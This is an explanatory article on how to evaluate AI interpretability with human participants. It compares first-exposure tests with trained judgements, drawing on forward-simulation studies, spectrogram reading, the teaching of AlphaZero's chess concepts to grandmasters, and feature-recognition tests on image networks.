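# Measuring AI interpretability with human participants: first exposure, training and expertise

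## What it means to measure interpretability with people

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how an AI model arrives at its outputs. Most current AI models are hard to understand because they are neural networks, which are very large collections of numbers. An automatic training procedure adjusts these numbers until the outputs fit the training examples, so no programmer writes the rules the model follows. An engineer can read every number in a network and still not know why it approved one loan application and refused another.

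Researchers try to close that gap with explanations. An explanation here means anything that somebody shows to a person to help them understand a model: a heatmap, a handful of example images, a written rule. A common kind is the attribution map, a heatmap that marks which parts of an input the model supposedly relied on. Other explanations describe a feature, which is a unit or direction inside a neural network that responds to some pattern in the input, such as a striped texture or a mention of Paris. (Many authors also use "feature" for a piece of the input itself, a pixel or a column in a table, so it pays to check which sense they have in mind.)

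Many explanations look convincing. To find out whether they help anyone, researchers have to show them to people and test what those people can then do.

### Interpretable to whom

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain something to a person, or to put it in words a person can follow. The definition does not specify which person. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of other surveys, defines interpretability more narrowly as the degree to which an insight makes sense given the domain knowledge of its intended audience.

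In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that the best explanation is always relative to its interpreter, because it depends on what the reader wants to do and which concepts they already have. Someone planning a crude correction to a model can use a coarser explanation than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour. A reader who already has all the concepts the model uses can follow straight away. Otherwise, some of the missing concepts are merely unfamiliar, and the reader can learn them with effort or a good translation. Others may be what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which no human could grasp. They treat the claim that few important concepts are alien as an unproven conjecture.

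H grows as people work with a model, which complicates measurement. After a week, a person has concepts they lacked on the first morning. A poor score from newcomers could therefore mean either that the explanation is useless or that it takes an afternoon to learn. Only a test after practice can begin to distinguish between the two.

Interpretability depends on the model, the explanation and the reader. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) similarly argues that the right level of detail probably depends on how long the user will study the explanation. A statement that a method scores 75% is incomplete without a description of who the participants were and how much practice they had. A different group might have scored 55% or 90% with the same heatmaps.

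### One trial of forward simulation

The most direct way to get such a score is forward simulation, a task in which a person predicts what the model will output. A prediction is correct if it matches the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, ran a study with 200 online participants. Each participant sees a wandering line, rather like a share price chart, on axes without labels. A heatmap over the line marks the stretch that mattered for the AI's decision. The participant has to predict whether the AI will assign the line to Class A or Class B. Nobody tells the participant the rule, which is that a peak in the marked stretch means A and a valley means B. The line alone is little help because the rest of it has peaks and valleys of similar size, and the heatmap alone is little help because it marks a place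 but not a class. To do well, the participant has to look where the heatmap points and work out which feature there determines the class.

In each of the first 20 trials, the participant answers and then sees what the AI chose. The next 20 trials give no feedback. The score is the share of answers in those last 20 trials that match the AI's, so 14 matches give a score of 0.70.

This is a forced-choice test, meaning that the participant must pick from a fixed set of answers. Such a test has a known chance level, which is the score a participant would get without understanding anything. Here it is 0.50, because half the curves belong to each class. With only 20 trials, a participant will get 14 or more right just by guessing about 6% of the time.

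The 51 participants who saw fully accurate heatmaps averaged 0.69, but few scored close to that average. Twenty-three scored 0.80 or better, and many of the others scored near chance. When Baer and colleagues shifted the heatmaps so that only 70% of the highlighted area covered the right stretch, the average fell to 0.54. The researchers used a rule they had written themselves instead of a trained AI, so they knew what a correct explanation looked like.

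Every group in that experiment saw some kind of heatmap, so the results cannot show how much a heatmap helps compared with no heatmap. Measuring that requires a no-explanation baseline, which is the score of people who had the same practice but saw no explanation. Chance-level accuracy is a poor substitute because people can learn a good deal about a model by watching its answers.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) used a forward test to measure whether explanations help people predict a model's output. Participants first studied 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations, then predicted the model's output on new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. The explained examples had to be separate from the test cases because some explanations reveal the model's output. LIME, for instance, approximates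 the model around one input with a short list of weighted factors, and the version that participants saw included the predicted output. Hase and Bansal also balanced the cases so that the model was wrong as often as it was right. Otherwise, a participant could have scored well by giving the correct answer and ignoring the model.

Participants tried to predict the output of a model that used a person's record to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They were correct about 71% of the time on average before they saw any explanation, and LIME added about 11 points. Both figures pool forward simulation with a counterfactual version, in which people predict the output for an edited input. Comparing accuracy after LIME only with the 50% expected by chance would have credited LIME with about 20 points that people had reached without it.

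Hase and Bansal attribute any gain in the second round to the explanations alone. That seems too strong for the forward test. Participants also saw the examples a second time and answered the same questions again, so some of the gain could have come from practice. A separate group that went through both rounds without explanations would have shown how much.

### Three kinds of evaluation

Most researchers who place such experiments in a wider classification of evaluations use Doshi-Velez and Kim's. In application-grounded evaluation, people do a real task with the system. For example, doctors make diagnoses, and the explanation is good if the diagnoses improve. Human-grounded evaluation uses a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Lay people can do it, so the experiments are cheaper and the pool of participants is larger. Forward simulation is an example. Functionally-grounded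 evaluation involves no people. It uses a computed quantity, such as how few factors a model uses, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate once experiments with humans have validated the proxy.

The scheme is a sensible guide to cost and realism, but it is less helpful on who the reader is, because it ties expertise to the task. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018) gives the usual reading, in which expert users do real tasks and non-experts do simplified ones. The original scheme also allows for domain experts on a shortened task. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) even classify a study of ordinary web workers as application-grounded, on the grounds that what matters is testing the people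 the system is intended for. Still, a researcher who moves from lay people on a toy task to doctors on a real one changes both the expertise and the task, so if the scores differ, nobody can tell which change was responsible.

The scheme hardly accounts for practice. Doshi-Velez and Kim come closest when they list factors that might give different tasks similar needs, including how long the user can spend on an explanation and how experienced the user is in the task. Neither factor measures how many times a person has predicted a particular model's output and learned whether the prediction was right. The scheme therefore puts a lay participant with 500 such trials in the same category as one with none.

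A first-exposure judgement, or one-shot judgement, is a person's answer the first time they see a particular explanation or feature. A trained judgement is one given after practice, feedback or teaching on the same model or kind of explanation. By this definition, the 20 scored answers in Baer and colleagues' experiment are trained judgements, though the training was light.

### What a participant can practise

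"After practice" is itself ambiguous, because a participant in one of these studies can get better at three separate things.

Participants in an interpretability study can learn three things. The first is the format of the test, including where to click, what the question means, and the odd rule that the right answer is whatever the model said. Learning the format has nothing to do with interpretability, so researchers want it finished before scoring begins. Participants can also get better at reading a kind of explanation. Someone who has learned what heatmaps do and do not reveal should be able to use that knowledge on another model. Finally, participants can learn the particular model's rules and typical errors, but this knowledge will be of little use with a different model.

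*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people read a model they had not seen before. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, participants worked out which meal or medicine a set of if-then rules would recommend for an alien. The researchers used aliens so that prior knowledge would not help, as the same group had done in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018). A tutorial and some practice questions taught participants the format and the general look of the rules, but each question introduced a new alien with its own rules. The researchers told participants this to discourage them from carrying conclusions over from one question to the next.

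The results also come from a select group. Lage and colleagues excluded anyone who failed both sets of practice questions, and after all exclusions 367 of the original 900 participants remained. They concede that some of those excluded could have learned the task with more training.

Baer and colleagues instead kept one rule for all 40 trials, so their participants practised all the skills at once. There are signs that some participants learned some of these skills but not others. Of the 23 people who scored 0.80 or better with accurate heatmaps, only 12 could describe the rule afterwards. Nine described a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. These 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without forming a correct picture of the AI, or they may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words. One open question is not enough to tell which. Across all conditions, some other participants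 mentioned only the highlighted areas, not the line beneath them. The heatmap itself may have been the obstacle for them.

Participants can also bring different kinds of knowledge to a study. Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject matter, such as a radiologist's knowledge of lungs. Machine-learning expertise is knowledge of how models work and fail. Tool expertise is knowledge of the particular explanation method, including which conclusions its output does not support. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), a checklist for describing explanation methods, recommends that developers state what background a reader needs and separate machine-learning knowledge from domain knowledge. A participant can be strong in one kind of expertise and a beginner in the others, so the word "expert" alone is a poor description in a paper's methods section.

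### Ratings and performance

Researchers often skip the test and ask people whether the explanation was clear, which is much easier. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey of work on describing features in words, found that human judges most often rate whether a description is correct and plausible. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), AI-written explanations of charts raised 128 participants' ratings of their own understanding by about a third of a scale point.

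*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) distinguishes subjective understanding, which people rate themselves, from objective understanding, which a task tests. A rating has no right answer and no chance level, so a person who has sincerely misunderstood can still give the highest rating. Psychologists call the tendency to overestimate how well one understands something the illusion of explanatory depth, and *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) lists it among the known ways in which understanding fails.

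A designer who chooses between explanations by participants' ratings can end up with the one that lets more of the AI's errors through. The clearest case comes from a study by Buçinca and colleagues, in which sixty-five participants judged whether plates of food exceeded a given share of fat, with advice from a simulated AI. The explanation for the advice was either a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised or a set of four similar plates. Most participants preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more. Yet when the AI's advice was wrong, they reached the right answer 63% of the time with the similar plates and only 48% with the lists.

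In other studies the ratings are merely uninformative. Hase and Bansal asked participants to score explanations from 1 to 7 and found no evidence that higher scores went with more correct predictions. For text, a step from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of anywhere from −2.9 to +5.2 percentage points, which they note does not prove that there is no link. In the experiment of Baer and colleagues, 37% of the people with the least accurate heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their group averaged 0.53, barely better than guessing. Ratings tracked accuracy to some extent among people who had accurate heatmaps and predicted well, but carried almost no information among those who predicted badly, the people a study most needs to identify.

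Lage and colleagues, however, found that ratings of difficulty rose and fell with the time people needed to answer, and suggested that ratings might sometimes serve as a cheap replacement. They cautioned that workers on Mechanical Turk earn more per hour when they answer faster, so they may simply dislike slow questions. The ratings also tracked only speed, not accuracy, which showed no clear trend.

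Ratings are still worth collecting, because people won't read an explanation they find tiresome, however well it works in the laboratory. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using ratings to complement measures of performance. Their results also suggest that forward simulation can mislead. When a separate group of 183 people had to predict the AI's decisions about the same plates, accuracy was 64% with either kind of explanation, so the difference in catching errors did not show up. Most of this group preferred the similar plates, which reversed the earlier preference. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the results differed because people who must predict the AI have to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can glance at the advice and move on.

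## Deciding how much practice participants should have

Researchers designing an interpretability study should first decide how much practice participants will have, because many other choices depend on it. They can recruit hundreds of people online for a ten-minute test, but for a test after 20 hours of training they will probably work with a dozen people, pay them to come back day after day, and prepare enough new test items that nobody can pass by remembering old ones. The amount of practice also changes what a score means. If newcomers get 80% right at a glance, the explanation is easy to read, but if they need a month of practice to reach that score, it is readable only for people who have that much time to learn it.

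### The case for first exposure

Many people will see only one explanation from a given model. For example, a bank turns down a loan application and sends the applicant a list of the factors that counted most against it. The applicant reads the list once and perhaps decides to appeal or to pay off a credit card. A score from participants who had 40 practice trials with feedback is not much use to this bank, because its customers won't get that practice.

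First-exposure tests also take less of each participant's time. With 100 hours of participants' time, a researcher can run 600 ten-minute sessions or train five people for 20 hours each. Five people is a risky sample size when scores vary as much as they did in Baer and colleagues' experiment, because the average over five people can be far from the true average.

A first-exposure test also requires no teaching, so the quality of the lessons can't affect the score. Training requires someone to write a tutorial, pick the examples and decide what feedback to give, and all of that affects how well participants do. Suppose one group learns to read heatmaps from a patient instructor and scores 80%, while another learns to use written rules from a confusing handout and scores 70%. The difference could come from the heatmaps or from the better teaching.

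This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a first-exposure score doesn't depend on teaching in the laboratory but still depends on what participants learned before they arrived. Nearly everyone has seen a weather map, so a coloured heatmap has an advantage over an unfamiliar kind of diagram, even if the diagram carries more information. That advantage is real for the bank, whose customers have seen weather maps too, but for a researcher who wants to know how much a new kind of explanation could eventually convey, it biases the comparison towards familiar formats.

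### The case for training

Some people use an interpretability tool every working day. A fraud analyst who checks a model's alerts for six months will use the tool on more than a hundred days after the first, and those later days matter more to the employer. A study of a tool for such users should test participants who have practised with it, just as an ultrasound scanner should be evaluated with people who have experience reading scans.

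Training can also change which method works better. Imagine that people predict a model's output correctly 65% of the time when they first see explanation A and 68% of the time after ten hours with it. With explanation B, they start at 55% and reach 85%. A would score higher in a first-exposure study, and it is the right choice for the loan applicant, but the analyst would make more accurate predictions with B after training.

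A deeper reason to train participants is to learn whether a model's concepts are merely unfamiliar or what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien. A newcomer will fail on both kinds, so a low first-exposure score can't distinguish them.

Chris Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks, suggested in 2019 how the ease of understanding models might change as they improve. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat more powerful ones are confusing, in Olah's view because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. As models approach human performance, their concepts become crisper and easier to recognise. Beyond human level, the concepts stay crisp but become increasingly alien. (Olah uses "alien" more loosely than Ayonrinde and Jaburi do, to include concepts that people could still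 learn.) Olah's evidence that concepts become clearer as models approach human performance came from experience with image-recognition networks, where InceptionV1 had clearer concepts than the older and weaker AlexNet. The claim that models become harder to understand beyond human level was a hypothesis.

If Olah is right, newcomers will do badly with both muddled models and very capable ones. Practice should help less with the muddled models, because they contain no clean ideas to learn. Olah expected very capable models to have abstractions that would be extremely useful to anyone who could internalise them, but that would take more and more effort to understand. First-exposure tests alone can't distinguish the two cases, so researchers who relied on them could conclude that the most capable models are impossible to understand when a few weeks of study would have been enough.

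There is some evidence that strong models move away from human concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) examined a neural network that plays chess at grandmaster level. Human concepts, such as control of the centre, were detectable with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play. This suggests that the deeper layers rely on something other than textbook concepts, or at least store them in a form that is harder to detect. It doesn't show whether a chess player could learn what is in those layers, which would require trying to teach it.

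### Learning to read speech spectrograms

People once misjudged another unfamiliar display, the spectrogram. It is a picture of sound in which time runs from left to right, pitch runs from bottom to top, and darker marks show more energy. Engineers have been able to print spectrograms since 1946, and a spoken sentence appears as blurred grey bands. To work out what the person said from the picture alone, a reader has to attend to many acoustic cues at once and interpret each in light of the others, as Lamel (1988) explains in *Formalizing Knowledge Used in Spectrogram Reading*. Attempts published in 1973 and 1974 had only limited success, and people could reasonably have concluded that the picture didn't contain enough information.

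Victor Zue, a speech scientist at MIT, taught himself to read spectrograms over several years. *Speech as Patterns on Paper* (Cole, Rudnicky, Zue and Reddy, 1980) reported that an expert reader could write down the sounds in an utterance without knowing anything about its words, and agreed with a panel of phoneticians 80% to 90% of the time, depending on the scoring method. Spectrograms therefore contain this information even when a reader has not yet learned to use it.

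Other people have also learned to read spectrograms, which suggests that the self-taught expert's skill was not simply an unusual gift. Instructors at the Oregon Graduate Institute taught spectrogram reading regularly for about ten years, at first with materials that Zue and his students had put together. In *Recognition of Speech Spectrograms*, Greene, Pisoni and Carrell (1984) trained eight novices with no background in phonetics on the much easier task of identifying single words from a list of 50. After about 20 hours, the novices were right more than 95% of the time for the speaker they had trained on.

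The researchers in that experiment then showed the novices pictures of new recordings of the same 50 words. Accuracy was 91% when the original speaker had made the recordings, 76% for another man, 76% for a woman and 48% for a synthetic voice. Guessing would give 2%, so the novices had learned something general about how speech looks, but they had also learned a good deal about one man's voice. Testing them only on the pictures from training would have overstated their skill, and the same could happen in an interpretability study.

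Spectrogram reading gives strong reason not to trust first impressions, but it is an easier case than interpreting a neural network. Every participant already spoke the language, so they knew the words and sounds they were looking for, and only the notation was new. A person studying a feature inside a model may have no existing concept that matches it. The spectrogram results show that people can learn a new way of displaying things they already know, but not how well they can learn concepts that are new to them.

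### Does enough training make anything look interpretable?

One objection to training participants is that they may learn to predict the model without using the explanation. With enough feedback, people can learn to predict almost any system that behaves regularly. If participants get a meaningless heatmap and see the model's answer in each of 5,000 trials, many will learn to ignore the heatmap and predict the model well. A careless researcher would then conclude that the heatmap works, and could use the same method to certify any explanation of any model that behaves regularly.

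The usual reply is that needing practice is a drawback, and that researchers should report it like any other drawback. An explanation that takes 20 hours to learn is worse, other things being equal, than one that takes 20 minutes. If researchers report the practice time, nobody has to decide whether the first is "really" interpretable. A hospital can use a result such as "80% correct after 20 hours" to work out whether the training is worth paying for, and a bank can see that its customers will never practice for that long.

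That reply is correct, but it answers only half of the objection. The hospital can learn from the number of hours how long people took to acquire the skill, but not whether they got it from the explanation or from watching the model's answers. If they got it from the answers, there was no need to buy the explanation. To find out, a researcher needs a no-explanation baseline with the same number of hours.

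Donald Michie, one of the founders of British AI research, included such a comparison when he defined three grades of machine learning in 1988. A weak learner only predicts better as it sees more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner can also teach what it has learned to a person, who must then perform better than someone who studied the same data alone. This last condition matters here because if people do just as well by studying the examples for the same length of time, the machine has not taught them anything.

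*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested the criterion with Metagol, a system that learns rules in the form of short logic programs. People who studied a set of examples could not work out the relation that connected them, but they could apply it correctly once they saw Metagol's definition. Some ideas are therefore hard for people to discover but easy for them to use. However, Metagol's output was already a readable rule. With a neural network, someone first has to find the idea among millions of numbers and turn it into something teachable.

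### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy, and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside it for ideas that human players lack, then tried to teach them to four current or former world champions.

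They started from the way AlphaZero chooses a move. It explores many possible continuations of the game and settles on one. For a given position, the researchers compared the continuation it chose with others it had explored and rated lower. They then looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that separated the two. In mathematical terms, they wanted the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values such that

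v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ is the network's activity t moves into the chosen continuation and z⁻ₜ is its activity t moves into a rejected one. Keeping the sum small leaves most entries of v at or near zero, which makes the concept more compact. If v satisfies the condition, the chosen plan contains at least as much of "something" as the rejected plan does, all the way along. For plans whose point is to avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They worked with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move, so that the ideas would be ones it had learned late.

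This procedure produces many vectors, and most are useless as lessons. Some represent ideas that people already know and others apply to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered the vectors twice.

The first filter tested whether each concept could be taught. The researchers collected positions that illustrate a concept and chose as the student an earlier, weaker copy of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, because any lesson from a stronger player might help. Students learned the concept faster from positions that illustrated it. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

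The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each remaining vector from patterns of network activity in AlphaZero's own games, and again from patterns in games between human grandmasters. They kept a vector only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

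The grandmasters saw only concepts selected because a neural network had already learned them from a few examples. Even if the grandmasters had mastered every one, nobody could conclude that humans can learn AlphaZero's concepts in general.

The human study had three phases. First, each grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Next, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's continuations. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers never named or described the concepts, so the grandmasters had to work out the common idea from the examples. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), allotted two hours to the first phase, one to the second and two to the third, so these already expert players had about an hour of teaching.

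In one example of what they were learning, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward to attack a knight, which tempted Black to chase the bishop away with a pawn, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had picked. The pawn move weakens the shelter around Black's king, which allows White to give up the queen a few moves later and come out ahead, so the detour only looks like a waste of time. Any strong player knows each of these ideas, but combining them goes against principles that players learn as children, and one grandmaster called a related idea "not natural". That player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

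All four grandmasters improved. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%, though these percentages are based on small counts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching | Gain in puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 1 |

The fourth grandmaster improved by a single puzzle. (The published gain of 6 percentage points fits a score of 7 out of 16, not the 7 out of 15 that the paper prints.) The four grandmasters together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. If all the puzzles were equally hard and the answers independent, luck alone would produce a gap that large only two or three times in a hundred, so their performance probably did improve.

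The results for individual concepts are much less reliable. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues conclude that people could learn the majority of the concepts, but four puzzles per concept in each phase are too few to support that. A player who learned nothing and solved about 36% of puzzles throughout would still improve on more than a third of the concepts by luck. The paper also reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, a measure of how much that average might vary by chance. But 8 rises, 3 ties and 2 falls imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is still more than twice that, but the evidence is much weaker than the published standard error suggests.

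The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. The grandmasters had seen the solutions to the first set of puzzles during the lesson, so they were given different ones afterwards. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two phases at random, which prevents a systematic difference in difficulty, but with 12 puzzles a chance difference is quite possible. The study also cannot separate learning the particular concepts from learning a more general lesson. After an hour with AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might have realised that the obvious move was usually wrong. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that the effect should be small, because players at this level already search for surprising moves routinely. That may be right, but one player's improvement from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12 is what one would expect if the player had at first misjudged what sort of answer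 the puzzles required.

The researchers had already used the right control on the student networks. A second group of grandmasters could have spent the same hour on AlphaZero's solutions to random positions. World champions are scarce, but four players would have been enough for a better design. Each could have taken the first and last tests on four concepts and had lessons on only two of them. Any rise in scores on the two untaught concepts would have measured the effect of everything except learning the concepts, such as warming up, getting used to the puzzles, and learning to distrust obvious moves.

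Without a control, it is also hard to tell why some scores failed to rise. The concept may have been beyond the player, or an hour may have been too short. Schut and colleagues suggest that more time, or a chance to play moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, might have produced deeper understanding. They fairly describe the work as a proof of concept and ask for a larger study. Their results make it plausible that people can learn something from the internals of a superhuman system, but give no reliable estimate of how much they can learn, how fast, or what share of the system's ideas.

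### A teaching experiment with a control group

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) provides better-controlled evidence from a far simpler task. It asked 1,155 people to collect points by making ten moves through a network of nodes, where each link added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. Because people tend to avoid losses, the researchers expected them to miss this strategy, and expected a learning program to find it within minutes by trying everything.

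The researchers arranged the participants in 30 groups, each with five successive "generations" of eight players. From the second generation on, players first tried the task alone and then chose someone from the previous generation to learn from. They watched that player's moves, copied them, and solved the same network themselves, four times over. In half the groups, three of the first-generation players were machines that had already found the best strategy. The other groups had only human players. People in both kinds of group therefore got the same practice and the same form of teaching, but the groups differed in whether a machine's discovery had entered them.

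In the groups without machines, only one person out of 600 discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 groups with machines, at least one person in the next generation learned it, and in 9 of them human players used it in every later generation, after the machines had gone. The networks were new each time, so nobody could succeed by memorising a route.

This comparison, which the chess study lacked, suggests that practice alone helps people very little. Hundreds of participants practised and imitated each other without coming close to the best strategy, while people who had the same practice plus a useful demonstration often learned it. It also shows that an idea can be almost impossible for people to find and still take only four demonstrations to teach, as Muggleton and colleagues had found with logical rules.

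Yet the strategy fits in one short sentence, unlike most of AlphaZero's ideas. The participants copied the machine's moves without looking inside it, and when Brinkmann and colleagues asked them to write down their approach, only 30% to 50% of the players in each later generation described the strategy. Learning a good strategy from a machine is also different from understanding how the machine works, because a person could adopt the strategy and still be unable to predict what the machine would do on an unusual network. A test of interpretability with trained participants therefore has to check whether they can predict the machine's behavior as well.

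### Matching the practice to the purpose

Participants should have about as much practice as the people who will eventually use the explanation. Testing people with much less practice will make the explanation look worse than it will be in use, and testing people with much more will make it look better. When the aim is to find out whether people can understand a model at all, as with AlphaZero, there is no typical user to match, so researchers should allow as much practice as the budget permits. Failure after an hour of practice is weak evidence that people would still fail after a month.

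Neither the chess study nor the network game compared groups with different amounts of practice, so the doses below are matters of judgement.

| Purpose of the study | Practice before scoring | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| See whether people affected by a single decision can follow its explanation | None with the explanation; a few unrelated items to teach the format | People who see the decision without the explanation |
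| Screen many designs cheaply | None, or a few minutes; retest the best designs after longer practice | The same items without an explanation |
| Judge a tool that analysts will use for months | Hours, spread over several days, on realistic cases | Analysts with the same hours and no explanation |
| Find out whether people can learn a model's unfamiliar concepts | As many hours as the budget allows, with new items for the test | The same hours spent on unrelated examples from the model |
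| Decide whether training is worth its cost | Several amounts, with a test after each | A no-explanation group tested at the same points |

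## Running a first-exposure test

In the best-developed first-exposure test, participants answer questions about single features inside image-recognition networks. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test for the network InceptionV1. A feature's activation is how strongly it responds to an image. The participant sees nine images with very high activation on one side of the screen and nine with very low activation on the other. These 18 reference images are the explanation. Two new photographs, one from each extreme, appear in the middle, and the participant picks the one that activates the feature strongly. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

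Borowski and colleagues tested feature visualisations, which are synthetic images that a program makes by adjusting random noise until the feature responds as strongly as possible. Ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs, included only as a baseline. Without any references, they were close to chance. In a second experiment, 23 people again did better with photographs, and the researchers found no significant difference between lay people and those familiar with this kind of neural network.

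In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) ran a harder version of the test. They showed people two copies of one photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asked which copy activated the feature more. People were right 67% of the time with synthetic reference images and about as often with photographs as references. With no references, they were still right 60% of the time. They could do this without knowing anything about the feature, because the main object in a photograph usually matters. Always picking the copy that left the main object visible would have scored 63%. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reused the task with 174 people and found that a newer way of making synthetic images helped them more than the older one.

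*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) is the largest study of this kind. It returned to the easier task and tested 767 features from nine models with workers on Mechanical Turk. Its procedure is a good template, though several steps need changes.

### Choosing the features

A network has thousands of features, so researchers have to sample them. Zimmermann and colleagues first drew a layer at random and then a feature within that layer. Drawing from all features at once would have favoured the later layers, which usually have more of them. Random sampling also keeps researchers from choosing only the clearest features, although Borowski and colleagues found that participants scored only slightly better on features picked for their clarity than on random ones.

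The number of features needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Zimmermann and colleagues decided that a gap of 10 percentage points between two models would matter in practice, and calculated from a pilot study that they needed about 86 features per model. They also wanted 30 answers per feature, which keeps the standard deviation of each feature's score to about 0.1. They thought a participant could answer 40 questions before getting bored. They settled on 84 features because 84 × 30 answers divided by 40 is exactly 63 participants.

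Thirty answers per feature is a lot if the aim is to score the whole model. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) collected a full set of answers on 80 features, then simulated smaller designs by dropping some of the data. With 30 of the features, the model score varied by about 0.014 around the full result. With all 80 features but only three answers on a single image for each, it varied by 0.028. They concluded that a fixed budget is better spent on many features than on many answers about each. The simulation slightly overstates the advantage of this choice, since any large subset of the 80 features will resemble the full set, but the reasoning is sound. A researcher who wants to know which individual features people understand still needs repeated answers about each one.

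### Choosing the images

To choose reference images, researchers run a large photo collection through the network and rank the photos by how strongly each activates the feature. In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues prepared 20 versions of the question for each feature. They took the top 180 photos as references and the next 20 as test images, then did the same at the bottom of the ranking. To keep the versions equally informative, they divided each set of 180 references into nine bands of 20 and gave each version one photo from each band. Using several versions keeps a feature's score from depending on a single photo.

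The choice of test images has a much larger effect. Both teams deliberately made the task as easy as possible by taking test images from the extremes. Zimmermann and colleagues then repeated the experiment for two models with the same references but less extreme test images. In the mildest version, they took the strongly activating image from the 99th percentile, so it activated the feature more strongly than 99% of the photos did. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and came close to chance with synthetic ones. Accuracy fell further at the 95th percentile. The features that people understood best in the easy test were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder tests.

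The question would be unfair if the less extreme images showed something different from the references. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the activations of 15 InceptionV1 features tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. This makes such a mismatch less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a feature could respond most strongly to dogs and a little less to car wheels without a gap in its activations.

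The 99th percentile is also less extreme than it sounds. The photos came from the ImageNet training set, which has about 1.28 million images, so nearly 13,000 images activate the feature more strongly than a photo at the 99th percentile. A high score on the easy test shows that people can recognise the feature's strongest examples. Anyone who wants to use a feature to predict what a model will do with ordinary photographs should test people on those too. At the least, a study should include two levels of difficulty and report the results separately.

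### Practice trials, attention checks and returning participants

In the 2023 study, participants completed at least five hand-picked practice trials and had to get them all right within a few attempts. Practice trials should use features that do not appear later, as in Borowski and colleagues' study. Instructions can avoid technical language. Lay participants in these studies were told that a computer program has "favourite" images and that they should pick another of its favourites.

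Attention checks, or catch trials, are questions that anyone who is looking at the screen will get right. Borowski and colleagues made them by reusing a reference image as the test image. Zimmermann and colleagues mixed five obvious trials into the 40 real ones and rejected anyone who missed more than one. A person clicking at random would pass that check 19% of the time, so a study needs other checks too. Zimmermann and colleagues also rejected people who spent less than 15 seconds on the instructions, finished in under 135 or over 2,500 seconds, or chose the image in the same position more than 90% of the time.

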